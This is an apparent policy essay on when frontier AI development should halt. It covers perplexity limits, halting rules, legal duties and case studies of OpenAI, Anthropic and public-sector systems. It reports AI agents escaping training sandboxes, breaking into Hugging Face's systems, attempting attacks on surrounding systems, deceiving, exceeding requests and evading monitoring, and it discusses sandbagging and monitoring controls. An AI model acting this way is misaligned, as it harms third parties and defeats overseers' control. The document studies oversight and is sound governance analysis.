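The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make AI more dangerous even if it slowed development.

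Kaplan has an interest in the outcome. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased November model has a much lower loss than its earlier models. A limit near today's best scores would therefore soon constrain his company. Still, the first objection is hard to dispute, and Pachocki had already conceded it. Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki named: scores are hard to compare between labs, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

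Larsen and colleagues worry most about progress that companies discover but don't use. While a limit holds back large training runs, researchers can keep finding more efficient ways to train. A company that breaks the limit, or any company once it is relaxed, can use those methods to jump ahead very quickly, and so could a thief who stole them. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. That would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement without any company crossing a perplexity limit.

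They still support the proposal, even in a simple form under which no lab trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. This would buy time, and labs could amend the rules as they found loopholes. Their one condition is that a reasonable third party judges whether labs comply, and they would prefer a version that also restricts unused progress.

Everyone in this exchange wants to use other measurements alongside perplexity. Pachocki proposed limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add the model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Those additions would catch a model like o3, but they have the same problems as capability tests, including that models can sandbag.

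Perplexity works best as an early warning. A developer can measure it before post-training begins, and an unexpectedly low score would be a good reason to hold the model back for more tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has announced a similar delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve future models. Anthropic will need some measure of capability to decide which models the delay covers, and two weeks is a short time to find abilities that may be hidden.

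## What a halt is, and who can order or lift one

Anthropic's 14-day wait delays only the use of a new model for research on later models. Other halts stop training, keep a finished model from customers, or end a project for good. People use "halt" and "pause" for all of these, so announcements can be hard to interpret. In August 2026, for example, eWeek reported in a picture caption in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI had halted frontier training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while continuing to train at a smaller scale.

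### What each kind of halt leaves running

| Action | Risk it removes | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a project | Harm from using the finished system | Theft or reuse of the data and the unfinished model, unless the organisation deletes them; any harm from the old way of working |
| Stopping a training run | Further growth in the model's abilities, and anything it might do while training | Theft or use of the copies saved so far |
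| Suspending some internal work | Harm through that work, such as an agent running code on the company's network | Harm through every other internal use |
| Withholding release | Misuse by outsiders, and mistakes that hurt customers | Theft, misuse by staff, and harm the model does inside the company |
| Limiting access | Harm from people outside the permitted group | Harm from permitted users, and from anyone who steals their accounts |
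| Withdrawing a released system | Future harm through the company's own service | Harm already done, copies that people have downloaded, and disruption for those who relied on the system |

Withholding release removes nearly all the risk from the hospital's triage model, because the model can't harm patients if no nurse uses it. Withholding release reduces the risk much less for a model that can break into computer networks, because that model could still attack the developer's own network.

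During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use other tools, so stopping the training run ends those actions as well as the learning. But developers save copies of the model during training, and staff can keep using the latest one unless the developers also restrict those copies.

Simkin and colleagues list several steps NVIDIA can take with a released model. It can reduce access when it detects misuse, go back to an earlier version, or stop offering the model. As a last resort, it can remove the model from the market entirely or delete it and its components. Going back to an earlier version lets customers keep a working product, but it only helps if that version doesn't have the same fault.

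### What a halting rule has to specify

A halting rule needs a trigger, a scope (which work stops), a person or body that decides, a deadline, a condition for resuming, and a way to record any decision to override it. Leaving one out can make the rule useless when it is needed.

In the earlier example, the hospital's nurses came to rely on the model, and after a year the under-triage score rose from 5 to 10, over the limit of 8. Suppose the hospital's safety officer works this out on a Monday morning, and the hospital has one of these two invented rules:

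| Element | Vague rule | Precise rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The risk becomes unacceptable | Any hazard scores over 8, or the team can't rule that out |
| Scope | "Appropriate action", which may include a pause | Staff switch the model off in the emergency department; testing on old records may continue |
| Who decides | Management | The safety officer, alone |
| Deadline | Promptly | Four hours |
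| Resuming | When the risk is acceptable again | Two assessors from outside the project score every hazard at 8 or lower after a supervised trial, and the board agrees |
| Override | No provision | Only the chief executive, who sends the board written reasons the same day; it lapses after a week |

Under the vague rule, the safety officer emails the head of the emergency department, who replies that near misses haven't hurt anyone. Management discusses the matter at its next meeting, three weeks later, and asks for four more weeks of data. This seven-week delay doesn't break the rule, but if the department sees 200 patients a day, the model will have ranked another 9,800 by the end of it.

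Under the precise rule, the model is off by early afternoon. The chief executive may think this is a mistake, because the model also catches some very sick patients whom the nurses miss, and may switch it back on. That could be the right decision, but the board will know about it that evening, and the chief executive will have to justify it again in a week.

The precise rule still works only if the score is honest. A safety officer who dreads the argument could rate the likelihood 1 instead of 2, and the rule wouldn't apply. It would help if the safety officer didn't report to the head of the emergency department.

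A four-hour deadline is far too long for some systems. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours.

The monitoring rule that OpenAI published in August 2026 is unusually precise. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule doesn't require the people on call to wait for the chief executive.

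OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if Control Room itself fails. If every step takes as long as OpenAI's targets allow, about an hour passes between the monitoring system detecting something and the model stopping. Almost all of that hour is spent raising the alarm and checking it, so halting the output faster would barely shorten the delay.

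An organisation can practise to find out whether it would meet its deadline. Simkin and colleagues describe regular safety drills in which NVIDIA rehearses its response to fast-moving emergencies. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave such drills a lower priority than continually attacking its own safeguards to test whether they hold. Those attacks are valuable, but they don't necessarily show whether the person on call knows how to stop a training run.

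**Resuming.** Developers tend to be vaguest about the conditions for restarting work. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had restored staff access to a paused model. The forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticises the company for doing so without first publishing how good the new safeguards had to be. It also calls OpenAI's rule for halting at Critical circular, because the company hasn't published the standard the safeguards have to meet. The post reports that a search of developers' policies and related research found many descriptions of what should trigger action, but no numbers for what would justify resuming.

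The criticism is largely fair, although some of OpenAI's later conditions are better. When OpenAI announced that its model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, it paused only the internal activities that fell short of its new security requirements. One of these requirements, which an engineer can test, is that breaking into a single workload or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet. The condition for restarting the largest training run is much looser, because OpenAI wants "more evidence of alignment" first but doesn't specify how much.

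The same forum post mentions a proposal by Alaga and Schuett to set the bar for resuming higher than the bar for halting. Suppose the hospital switches its model off when it misses more than 1% of critically ill patients. If 1% is also the limit for resuming, a model whose true miss rate is exactly 1% would pass about half its retests by luck, and the team could repeat the test until it passed. Requiring 0.7% or lower would make passing by luck much harder, especially if the hospital also limits the number of retests.

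OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an organised, evidence-backed argument about the risk. Under such a rule, a run can't continue until somebody has made the case for it, so nobody has to prove that it is dangerous to stop it. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still working on a framework for the practice.

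### When NIST says to cease, and when to proceed

NIST's framework includes a short halting provision. NIST writes that if an AI system presents unacceptable risk, work on the system and its use "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk well enough. It gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

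This provision has a trigger, a scope and a loose condition for resuming, but it doesn't name a decision-maker or set a deadline. The trigger is also hard to apply to ordinary products. The hospital's score of 10 means a 5% to 20% chance of a death or lasting injury within a year, which is serious but not obviously "imminent", so the hospital still needs its own threshold.

The words "in a safe manner" matter once people depend on a system. If the nurses have grown careless about ranking patients, switching the model off without warning could make under-triage worse for a while. A hospital could plan for this by keeping enough experienced nurses on each shift to work without the model.

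NIST treats the decision to proceed as a separate step. In *Manage*, part of its online playbook for the framework, it asks organisations to determine whether a system achieves its intended purpose and whether its development or deployment should go ahead. It describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice. It also says that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem, and asks organisations to consider alternatives that don't use it.

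A project can fail at this step without breaching any threshold. Suppose both of the hospital's hazards score 8 or lower, but the model moves only three patients a month up the list, and the nurses would have caught two of them anyway. The model is safe enough to use, but its benefit is probably too small to justify using it.

If the organisation goes ahead, NIST suggests documenting which of the remaining risks it has accepted, transferred or done little to reduce, and telling the organisations that will use the system about them. This is close to a record of overrides, although NIST doesn't specifically ask for the name of the person who accepted the risk.

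### Who decides

Requiring a person's approval is a simple way to give them the power to halt a project, because it waits until they agree. In NVIDIA's scheme, as Simkin and colleagues describe it, only projects at the top two levels need approval. The leader of the business unit must approve those at MR4, and an independent committee must approve those at MR5.

The arrangement for MR4 is weaker. A business unit's leader is usually also responsible for its sales, so the person who can refuse has strong reasons to agree. The committee at MR5 is better placed to refuse, but Simkin and colleagues don't say who appoints it or whether the company's executives can overrule it.

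Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends releasing a model, testing it further or adding safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them or order a different course.

The advisory group can't block a decision. OpenAI says its leaders may decide without the group's participation, so that it can't "filibuster". The same leaders appoint the group's members and chair, and may renew members' one-year terms. An adviser who often recommends delays could therefore lose their seat within a year. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but the framework has no separate requirement to record why leaders rejected the group's advice.

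That leaves the board as the only real check on the chief executive. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require its approval before a release, and a later reversal may come too late, especially if people have already downloaded the model.

Whoever decides whether to halt a project also needs people to supply the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over whether OpenAI is still as able as before to supply it. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team remains.

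Some governments use the rating itself to decide whether a project stops. In the *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft*, written for the Australian Capital Territory, a project team rates its risks against eight ethics principles. The highest risk and the number of risks ranked medium or above determine whether the team should proceed, proceed with more safeguards, or stop. No executive has to make the difficult decision to cancel the project. The weakness is that the team fills in the form itself and knows which answers lead to "stop".

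The neighbouring state of New South Wales, whose framework is mandatory for its government agencies, sends projects with the highest rating to its AI Review Committee rather than stopping them. Before a recent redesign, according to Australian Government Architecture, agencies escalated a project to the committee if the risk remained high after all safeguards. Digital NSW's *AI for public servants* gives the current ratings as low, medium and high. In an example from NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, a chatbot that helps people apply for services rates high, so the agency has to complete privacy, security and legal reviews, among other safeguards, and submit the chatbot to the committee. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* also mentions a "critical" rating, but systems with that rating go to the same committee.

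The redesign took some discretion away from agencies. Apolitical points out that the framework now generates the required follow-up from an agency's answers, so the agency can't finish the assessment and decide that nothing more is needed. CSIRO, the national science agency, helped with the redesign and says the framework moved from rating likelihood and impact to assessing "intrinsic" risk. If that means risk before safeguards, an agency can no longer avoid the committee by being optimistic about how well its safeguards will work.

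A template from the NSW Ombudsman provides a middle course. If a system makes decisions in real time and has high-risk features, such as acting without human input in ways that could harm people's wellbeing, the team must not proceed until it gets advice from the legal, governance and risk branch, which is outside the team. This is probably the best of the Australian arrangements for ordinary projects, provided the branch is willing to say no and managers can't ignore its advice.

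### What the law requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until the provider can judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The overall test matters because many small risks can add up to a large one. But the Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, and the provider is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

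A provider that can't make a system's risk acceptable may not put it on the EU market, but Article 9 doesn't require the provider to stop developing it, and the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before that point. Two other articles cover systems already in use. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, an organisation using a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For a hospital in the EU with a faulty triage model, Article 26 is the clearest legal duty to halt.

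The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers earlier stages of work but fewer developers, since it applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to go ahead with developing, marketing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns this into a policy that a company could adopt, under which it responds to unacceptable risk by adding safeguards and assessing the model again before going on. METR also quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, so the duty to assess and reduce its risks starts long before release.

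The word "acceptable" is again the difficulty, because each developer sets its own criteria. METR's *Common Elements* (2025), a comparison of developers' safety policies, found no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. The Code is also voluntary, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models are binding. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, including by recalling a model. An outside body can therefore now order a withdrawal in the EU even if the developer considers the risk acceptable.

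The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote partly to meet the Code, follows the same pattern. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. If it finds the risk acceptable, it records why. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. But the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release, and under that framework the chief executive decides.

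California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it, but has no such rule about when a developer may proceed. In the words METR quotes, the framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" matters including its thresholds, its safeguards, and its review of both before deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A developer that has promised to halt at a certain threshold could be fined for continuing, but SB 53 doesn't require a halt if the developer has promised only to consider a pause.

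New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

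Stan reports that some American lawmakers now want AI systems to have kill switches. A law requiring them could ensure that a developer can stop a model quickly. It would still have to specify when the developer must use the switch and who may turn the model back on.

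## Projects that were stopped, and what stopped them

OpenAI's model Astra is the best-documented case of a capability threshold slowing work on a frontier model. A security incident in July 2026 also contributed, because OpenAI had already paused some of its training in response. The company's posts describe both in enough detail to work out roughly what each one caused.

### The Hugging Face incident

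In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated (Fortune, 2026), but it did not involve Astra.

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause covered some of Astra's training, and the company used the time to better isolate its training systems, expand its monitoring and strengthen its alignment training.

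OpenAI did all of this without a capability threshold requiring it. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. The unnamed model can't have had a Critical designation either, because Astra later became the first model to get one. So models below the level at which OpenAI's framework calls for a halt had already broken into another company.

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. The gap was in its research monitoring, which had focused on the work the company considered riskiest and had not covered every run that used tools.

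### From "cannot rule out" to release

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A model with such capabilities can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company announced the finding the next day.

OpenAI paused internal activities involving its Astra model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release.

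The halt was partial. Fortune (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as having committed OpenAI to pause development once a model reached the Critical threshold, but Astra work that met the new requirements continued. The framework's literal wording only requires a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI listed many of them in the same announcement. In practice, the halt was stricter than this wording requires, because each piece of work had to meet the requirements before it could restart.

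As of 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. The company was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which is sensible because stopping safety work can make a halt last longer. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

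The large run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place. This run was for future versions of Astra, so the version OpenAI was about to release didn't depend on it. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold a few days later.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, having previously said only that it could not rule this out. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate tests led by experts, it broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

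OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. Selected organisations got access first, and paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). After the halt on release ended, the strongest cybersecurity functions stayed limited to a small group of testers.

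The 27 days don't measure the delay, because OpenAI had not announced a release date and would have needed some of that time for testing anyway.

### What the incident caused and what the threshold caused

| What stopped | Cause | For how long | What allowed it to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet-capable tools in research clusters | Incident | Varied by workload | Stronger controls on each workload |
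| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Mainly the incident | Two weeks | Hardened training systems and wider monitoring |
| Internal Astra work below the new security requirements | Threshold | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | Meeting the requirements |
| Astra's release | Threshold | Until 3 September | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
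| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI cites both | Already on hold by 18 August, restarted 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |

The causes can't be separated completely. In its 18 August post, OpenAI gave both events as reasons for slowing down and added a third, rapid progress in its internal research. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes them as part of a broader tightening of standards. But in September the company linked the two-week pause directly to the Hugging Face incident.

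The threshold most clearly affected Astra. Astra had played no part in the break-in, so without the framework OpenAI would have had less reason to single it out. It's less clear whether OpenAI would have enforced the threshold as firmly if it hadn't just seen an embarrassing demonstration of what weaker models could do.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

To release a Critical model, OpenAI must find that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Most of its published results compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built tests, based on the hardest tasks from the July evaluation, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra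 never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

These are large improvements over Sol, but they don't show that the risk is low enough. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past other filters and the company's monitoring of suspicious accounts. But OpenAI didn't say how often the safeguards as a whole could fail before the risk would be too high, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly Astra passed.

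OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. It released Astra anyway, arguing that the model was less likely to break security rules and that monitoring was a second layer of defence. That might be a reasonable trade-off, but a rule requiring every safeguard to be at least as strong as before would have prevented the release.

### A second pause at OpenAI

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run reached the public internet, which OpenAI had meant to make impossible. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. This halt was broader than the one in August, which allowed work that met the new requirements to continue.

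The run was stopped because the incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions, not because of a score or a capability threshold. In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Given the gap, the argument for continuing no longer held. A practical advantage of this kind of trigger is that nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before deciding to stop.

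Before resuming, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more testing in which people attacked the system. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, in environments cut off from the internet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause was somewhat shorter, since OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run.

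The episode reflects badly on the August restart. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient. The company put its list of required controls in place, resumed work, and found a gap in them within a month. The August pause may still have helped, because the new controls may have prevented other incidents. But having skilled people try and fail to defeat the controls is stronger evidence that they work than completing a list of improvements, so the September conditions were better because they included such a test.

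### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had released earlier that month. It had planned to release Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

The problem was how the model behaved. Beaumont (2026) writes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that it showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and that it would go beyond a request without asking for further directions. Persistence helps an agent finish a long job, but it becomes dangerous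 when the agent treats a restriction as one more obstacle.

Beaumont's report describes the halt as a delay, while Ray's describes it as a decision not to release the model at all. Ray's description fits what happened next. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, which was already on sale, but the new Astra with the original GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. OpenAI seems to have skipped version 6.1 of its strongest model and sold a better one seven weeks later, at token prices 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

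The halt permanently ended work on one model but only briefly interrupted the product line. This is normal in other industries, where a manufacturer may scrap a faulty prototype and carry on with the design. A count of cancelled models would therefore be a poor measure of how much a company had slowed down.

OpenAI withheld version 6.1 because of what it tended to do with its abilities, which capability thresholds don't measure. Those thresholds can't explain why OpenAI withheld 6.1 but released 6.2, since the models before and after 6.1 were both over Critical, its highest cybersecurity threshold. The original Astra went on sale with that rating. GPT-6.2 Astra has it too, and is also rated High in AI self-improvement and in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

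"The bar" is therefore the most important limit in this case, and the least visible. Jain's statement could mean that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded a maximum rate of deception OpenAI had set before testing, or that researchers were worried by the results and made a judgement without a fixed limit. The difference matters for predicting whether the company would make the same decision again under more commercial pressure.

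### Anthropic's pauses, and the pressure from staff

Incidents also led Anthropic to halt some work in 2026. On 1 September, the company disclosed that it had temporarily paused some training and cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents it had disclosed in July, and briefly stopped its own tests of such models.

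Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had not appeared to be slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Anthropic's insistence, only days before, that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. Anyone comparing the two companies that week had to rely on what each chose to publish.

Some people in the industry credited outside pressure for the pauses. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Fortune (2026) quotes a popular pseudonymous commentator who wondered whether the pauses were a success for the letter and hoped the companies would act "proactively" next time.

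The letter may have made a pause easier to announce, since a company that slows down alone has to explain itself to investors and customers. But there is little evidence that the letter caused the pauses. The incidents prompted the letter, so the pauses would have come after both even if the letter had made no difference. OpenAI's posts also give specific technical reasons, and what OpenAI paused matches those reasons fairly closely.

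Anthropic's next halt, unlike the previous one, was not a response to an incident. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz reports that Amodei called the decision proactive. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to safety projects. It also postponed some product launches (IANS, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, 2026) but kept its existing models on sale.

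Delaying the start of a training run costs less than interrupting it later. It also means there are no new weights to steal and no half-trained model that staff are tempted to start using. But there is no model to test yet, so the company has to base its decision on a forecast of what the model will be like and on the state of its defences.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is "substantial", because the American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't obviously mind the delay, though other news could have moved the price.

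Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. This condition for resuming is loose, because the company will decide for itself whether it is satisfied. The delay is also hard to check from outside, because Amodei announced it on the last day of November, when little or no time was left before the original start date, and companies often start large projects late for ordinary reasons. The staff transfers and postponed products are better evidence that the company gave something up. Amodei doesn't regard the delay as a step towards stopping AI development. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, and wants to slow development enough to manage the risks.

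### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Governments have stopped many ordinary AI systems, which usually used far less computing power and risked more direct harm to particular people. Amsterdam's Smart Check is an unusually instructive case because the city tried hard to build a fair system, tested it on real welfare applications and then gave it up. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

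Smart Check was meant to pick out welfare applications that caseworkers should investigate for fraud or mistakes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and choose them more fairly. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

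Leaving out nationality didn't prevent bias. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, probably because some of the remaining characteristics were linked to background. The team reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others, to spread the model's mistakes more evenly. This largely worked on the old data.

The city then ran a three-month pilot in 2023 on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about half a million euros.

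The pilot revealed a problem that the earlier tests could not, because the training data came from people whom officials had already decided to investigate, while the pilot covered people who were simply applying. A correction that balances the errors in the first group may not balance them in the second. The team could have reweighted the data again, but it would have had little reason to expect the next correction to work any better.

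Smart Check would probably have passed most of the earlier checkpoints described here. The EU's AI Act would class it as high-risk, but that doesn't by itself stop a project. At the design stage, a scoring team could have defended a modest residual risk score by pointing out that the model left out certain characteristics and could be inspected, and that a caseworker would make the final decision.

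Before there were any results, Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advises the city on welfare and includes benefit recipients, opposed any use of an algorithm to judge applicants. The city went ahead anyway, then stopped the project after the pilot. The failed test seems to have been decisive, but the objections probably made it easier for politicians to give up than to try again. Better test results might have been enough for the city, but no error rate would have won over a council member who thought the whole approach treated poor people as suspects.

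### Why public bodies cancel systems

The fullest count of such cases is *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden, Jessica Brand, Ina Sander and Harry Warne, published by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University. It covers 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. In about half the cases, the public body doubted that the system worked well enough. Other common factors were criticism from civil society groups, critical press investigations and legal action. Many cases involved more than one of these factors.

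A model for predicting violent crime, developed with West Midlands Police in England, failed in the first of these ways. WIRED reported in 2020 that the developers had believed it was up to 75% accurate, then found a coding error in how they had defined the training data. Once they corrected it, accuracy fell below 20%. The police had never used the model in operations, and the developers abandoned that version. This is close to a case of a score halting a project, but the score measured performance rather than risk. The model was too inaccurate to be useful, so nobody had to estimate how much harm it would do.

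Legal challenges stopped other projects. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the Dutch government's SyRI system, which combined data from many agencies to find people at risk of committing benefit fraud, violated the right to private life. That August, the British Home Office withdrew a tool that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green, after campaigners brought a legal challenge over its use of nationality. Both systems had been running for years and had already affected people. A legal challenge usually needs someone the system has affected, so it is a poor way to stop a project during development.

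*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), by Nari Johnson and colleagues, examines 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of harm or possible harm, and describes six phases that the cases tend to go through. People discover a problem, diagnose it, publicise it and discuss it with the organisation, which then decides what to do and shuts the system down. The phases can repeat. On this account, outsiders often do much of the work that a risk assessment is supposed to do before release.

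### Has a score alone ever ended a project?

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a numerical risk score alone ended an AI project. The nearest cases differ in important ways. Astra crossed a capability threshold and went on sale within a month. GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet a standard for its behaviour, but OpenAI did not describe a score. Smart Check and the West Midlands model failed tests of how well they worked.

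Scores may have stopped projects without leaving a public record. If a hospital drops a triage model at the design stage because it scored 15 against a limit of 8, the most likely record is a line in the minutes of a meeting. Nobody has been hurt, so no journalist investigates and nobody sues. Canada's federal departments publish their impact assessments before a system goes into production, but a project that ends earlier may leave nothing to publish. A company has even less reason to announce that it spent a year developing a product it then judged too dangerous to sell.

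Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is a rare example of a project that was cancelled quietly but later became public. The tool rated job applicants from one to five stars, and by 2015 the company had realised that it was treating women unfairly. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters broke the story in October 2018, citing people familiar with the work.

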